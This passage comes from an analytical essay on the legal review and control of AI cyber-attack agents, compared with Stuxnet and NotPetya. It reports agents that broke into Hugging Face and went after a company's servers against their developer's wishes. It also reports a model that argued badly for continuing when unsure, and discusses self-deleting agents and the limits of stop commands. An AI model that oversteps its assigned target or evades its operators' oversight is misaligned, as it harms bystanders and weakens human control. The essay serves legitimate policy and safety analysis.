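Maschmeyer's evidence is also quickly becoming outdated. He attributes the weakness to the kind of AI model now in use and accepts that a different kind might not share it. But the models he wrote about have kept improving, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the servers of a specific company, which they had chosen themselves against their developer's wishes. The case weakens the argument that agents cannot reach a specific target, but adds to the doubt about whether operators can keep agents to the target they were assigned.

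### Legal review of a tool that adapts

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), an account of an expert panel, reports that US policy requires a legal review before the country acquires a cyber weapon. Under the Pentagon's manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon, so an AI agent acquired as a general tool for exploring networks might receive a lighter review, even if someone later ordered it to sabotage one.

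The panel's account also mentions a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It requires legal review when the military buys or modifies such a weapon, and three senior officials must confirm that the system meets seven criteria before formal development begins. However, the directive's 2023 text excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so its stricter process would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE unless a later edition changed this.

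Pouw and Pijpers question whether a legal review can cover a system that may act differently after the review. A lawyer who had reviewed Stuxnet's conditions could have known that a given copy would still follow them a year later. For an AI agent, the lawyer would have to consider the model, its instructions and the software around it together. OpenAI's agents behaved very differently under different instructions and software, so a lawyer would learn little from reviewing the model alone.

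Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, which is hard to estimate when a tool's actions are not fixed in advance. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop held by American and Dutch military academics in November 2025. The participants thought that the effects of malicious software that writes or changes its own code might be harder to foresee. They also found that the available tests often do little to reduce commanders' uncertainty. A commander acting in good faith may therefore struggle to judge whether relying on such a tool is reasonable, and so lawful.

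Under common interpretations of the law, fewer precautions are feasible when an operation moves fast, so it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. This makes sense for a defender who has seconds to respond, but it is a weaker excuse for an attacker who spends months preparing an operation and then hands it to an agent too fast to supervise, because the attacker created the shortage of time.

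The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan and decide upon an attack". Pouw and Pijpers point out that people generally take part in planning, but that their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. If a commander orders an agent to disable a depot's server, and the agent disables a civilian internet provider to do so, no person has decided on the attack on the provider.

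The panel answered that machines bear no legal liability, so people must plan for machine error earlier and more thoroughly. Commanders must also watch for signs of unintended behavior by a system and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful. A tool that reports back as little as possible, as the ECHOTRIBBLE documents require, would give them few such signs.

Lawyers who thoroughly review the same AI-driven program could still reach opposite conclusions, because the definition of an attack is unsettled. Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies using the same program against a common enemy. It disables military systems and, through them, civilian services, with severe consequences for the population. One ally considers this an attack and applies the rules on distinction and proportionality. The other does not consider it an attack, so it does not consider itself bound by those rules.

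The panel and the workshop both concluded that AI makes existing legal duties harder to meet but doesn't change the law itself. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue that existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed for autonomous cyber agents, according to IAPS's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a notice from their research institute. These views are compatible, because rules can apply to a tool they were not designed for, and a commander may still lack the information needed to follow them. In that case, the law already gives the commander a reason not to use the tool.

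Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, wants the United States to lead this field but argues that it can do so only if government and industry create appropriate safeguards. At least some supporters of such tools are therefore also concerned about control.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone deciding whether to approve a tool could ask the same seven questions about fixed code and about an AI agent. The agent in this table is hypothetical. It has been ordered to disable the supply system at one military depot and to leave civilians alone, but it chooses its own route and has little contact with its operators.

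| Question | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Hypothetical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target uniquely described? | Nearly, in the 2007 version; less so later | No | In words that the agent must interpret |
| What may it touch on the way? | Step 7 computers at first, later most Windows computers | Any Windows computer it could reach | Whatever it judges necessary and permitted |
| What happens in doubt? | The payload stays inactive | It attacks without checking for a particular target | It depends on the agent's judgement |
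| Can anyone stop it? | Not once the payload is on a controller | No known way to recall it | Only while operators can reach it |
| Can testers check its limits? | Largely, on a copy of the plant | Yes, but it had few | Only by sampling |
| Who answers for errors? | No government has accepted responsibility | Russia denies responsibility; US prosecutors charged six officers | The state and its commanders, if anyone can prove what happened |
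| What remains afterwards? | Inactive copies and reusable code | Wiped computers and reusable code | Perhaps stray copies and altered systems |

Fixed code is easier to judge than an AI agent, but it can still be indiscriminate. NotPetya's rules were as fixed as Stuxnet's, and a reviewer with access to its code could have predicted that it would damage almost any Windows computer it entered, which was good reason to reject it. An AI agent with imperfect limits might harm far fewer bystanders than NotPetya did, even if it was less predictable.

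The agent's description of its target is less exact than it looks. A valve at Natanz either had a label such as A26 or did not, but "the supply system at the depot" might refer to a server that the army rents from a civilian company, which also keeps other customers' orders on it. Two lawyers could disagree about whether the agent's instructions cover that server, and the agent might interpret them differently from one run to the next.

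How an AI agent will handle doubt is the hardest thing to establish before release. An instruction to stop when unsure protects bystanders only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Mythos 5 tended to produce bad arguments for continuing.

A stop command has limits too. The operators of Flame, a spying program related to Stuxnet, could send a command that wiped it from infected computers, according to Raymond and colleagues. But an agent behind an air gap might not receive such a command, and one that rarely contacts its operators might receive it too late. The operators also have to know that something has gone wrong.

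Responsibility for an AI agent's error is clearer in law than it would be in practice. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who violated the laws of war, and US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does. Investigators applying such rules would need to know what the agent did and what its commander could have foreseen. Stuxnet carried a log that let outsiders trace its path, but an agent that deleted itself might destroy such evidence, and the owner of a computer it had passed through might not know what to repair.

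Self-deletion could also make the tool harder for others to reuse, since imitators cannot study a program they never find. But if one copy failed to delete itself, it might be more useful to them than Stuxnet's payload was, because they might be able to give a general agent a new target.
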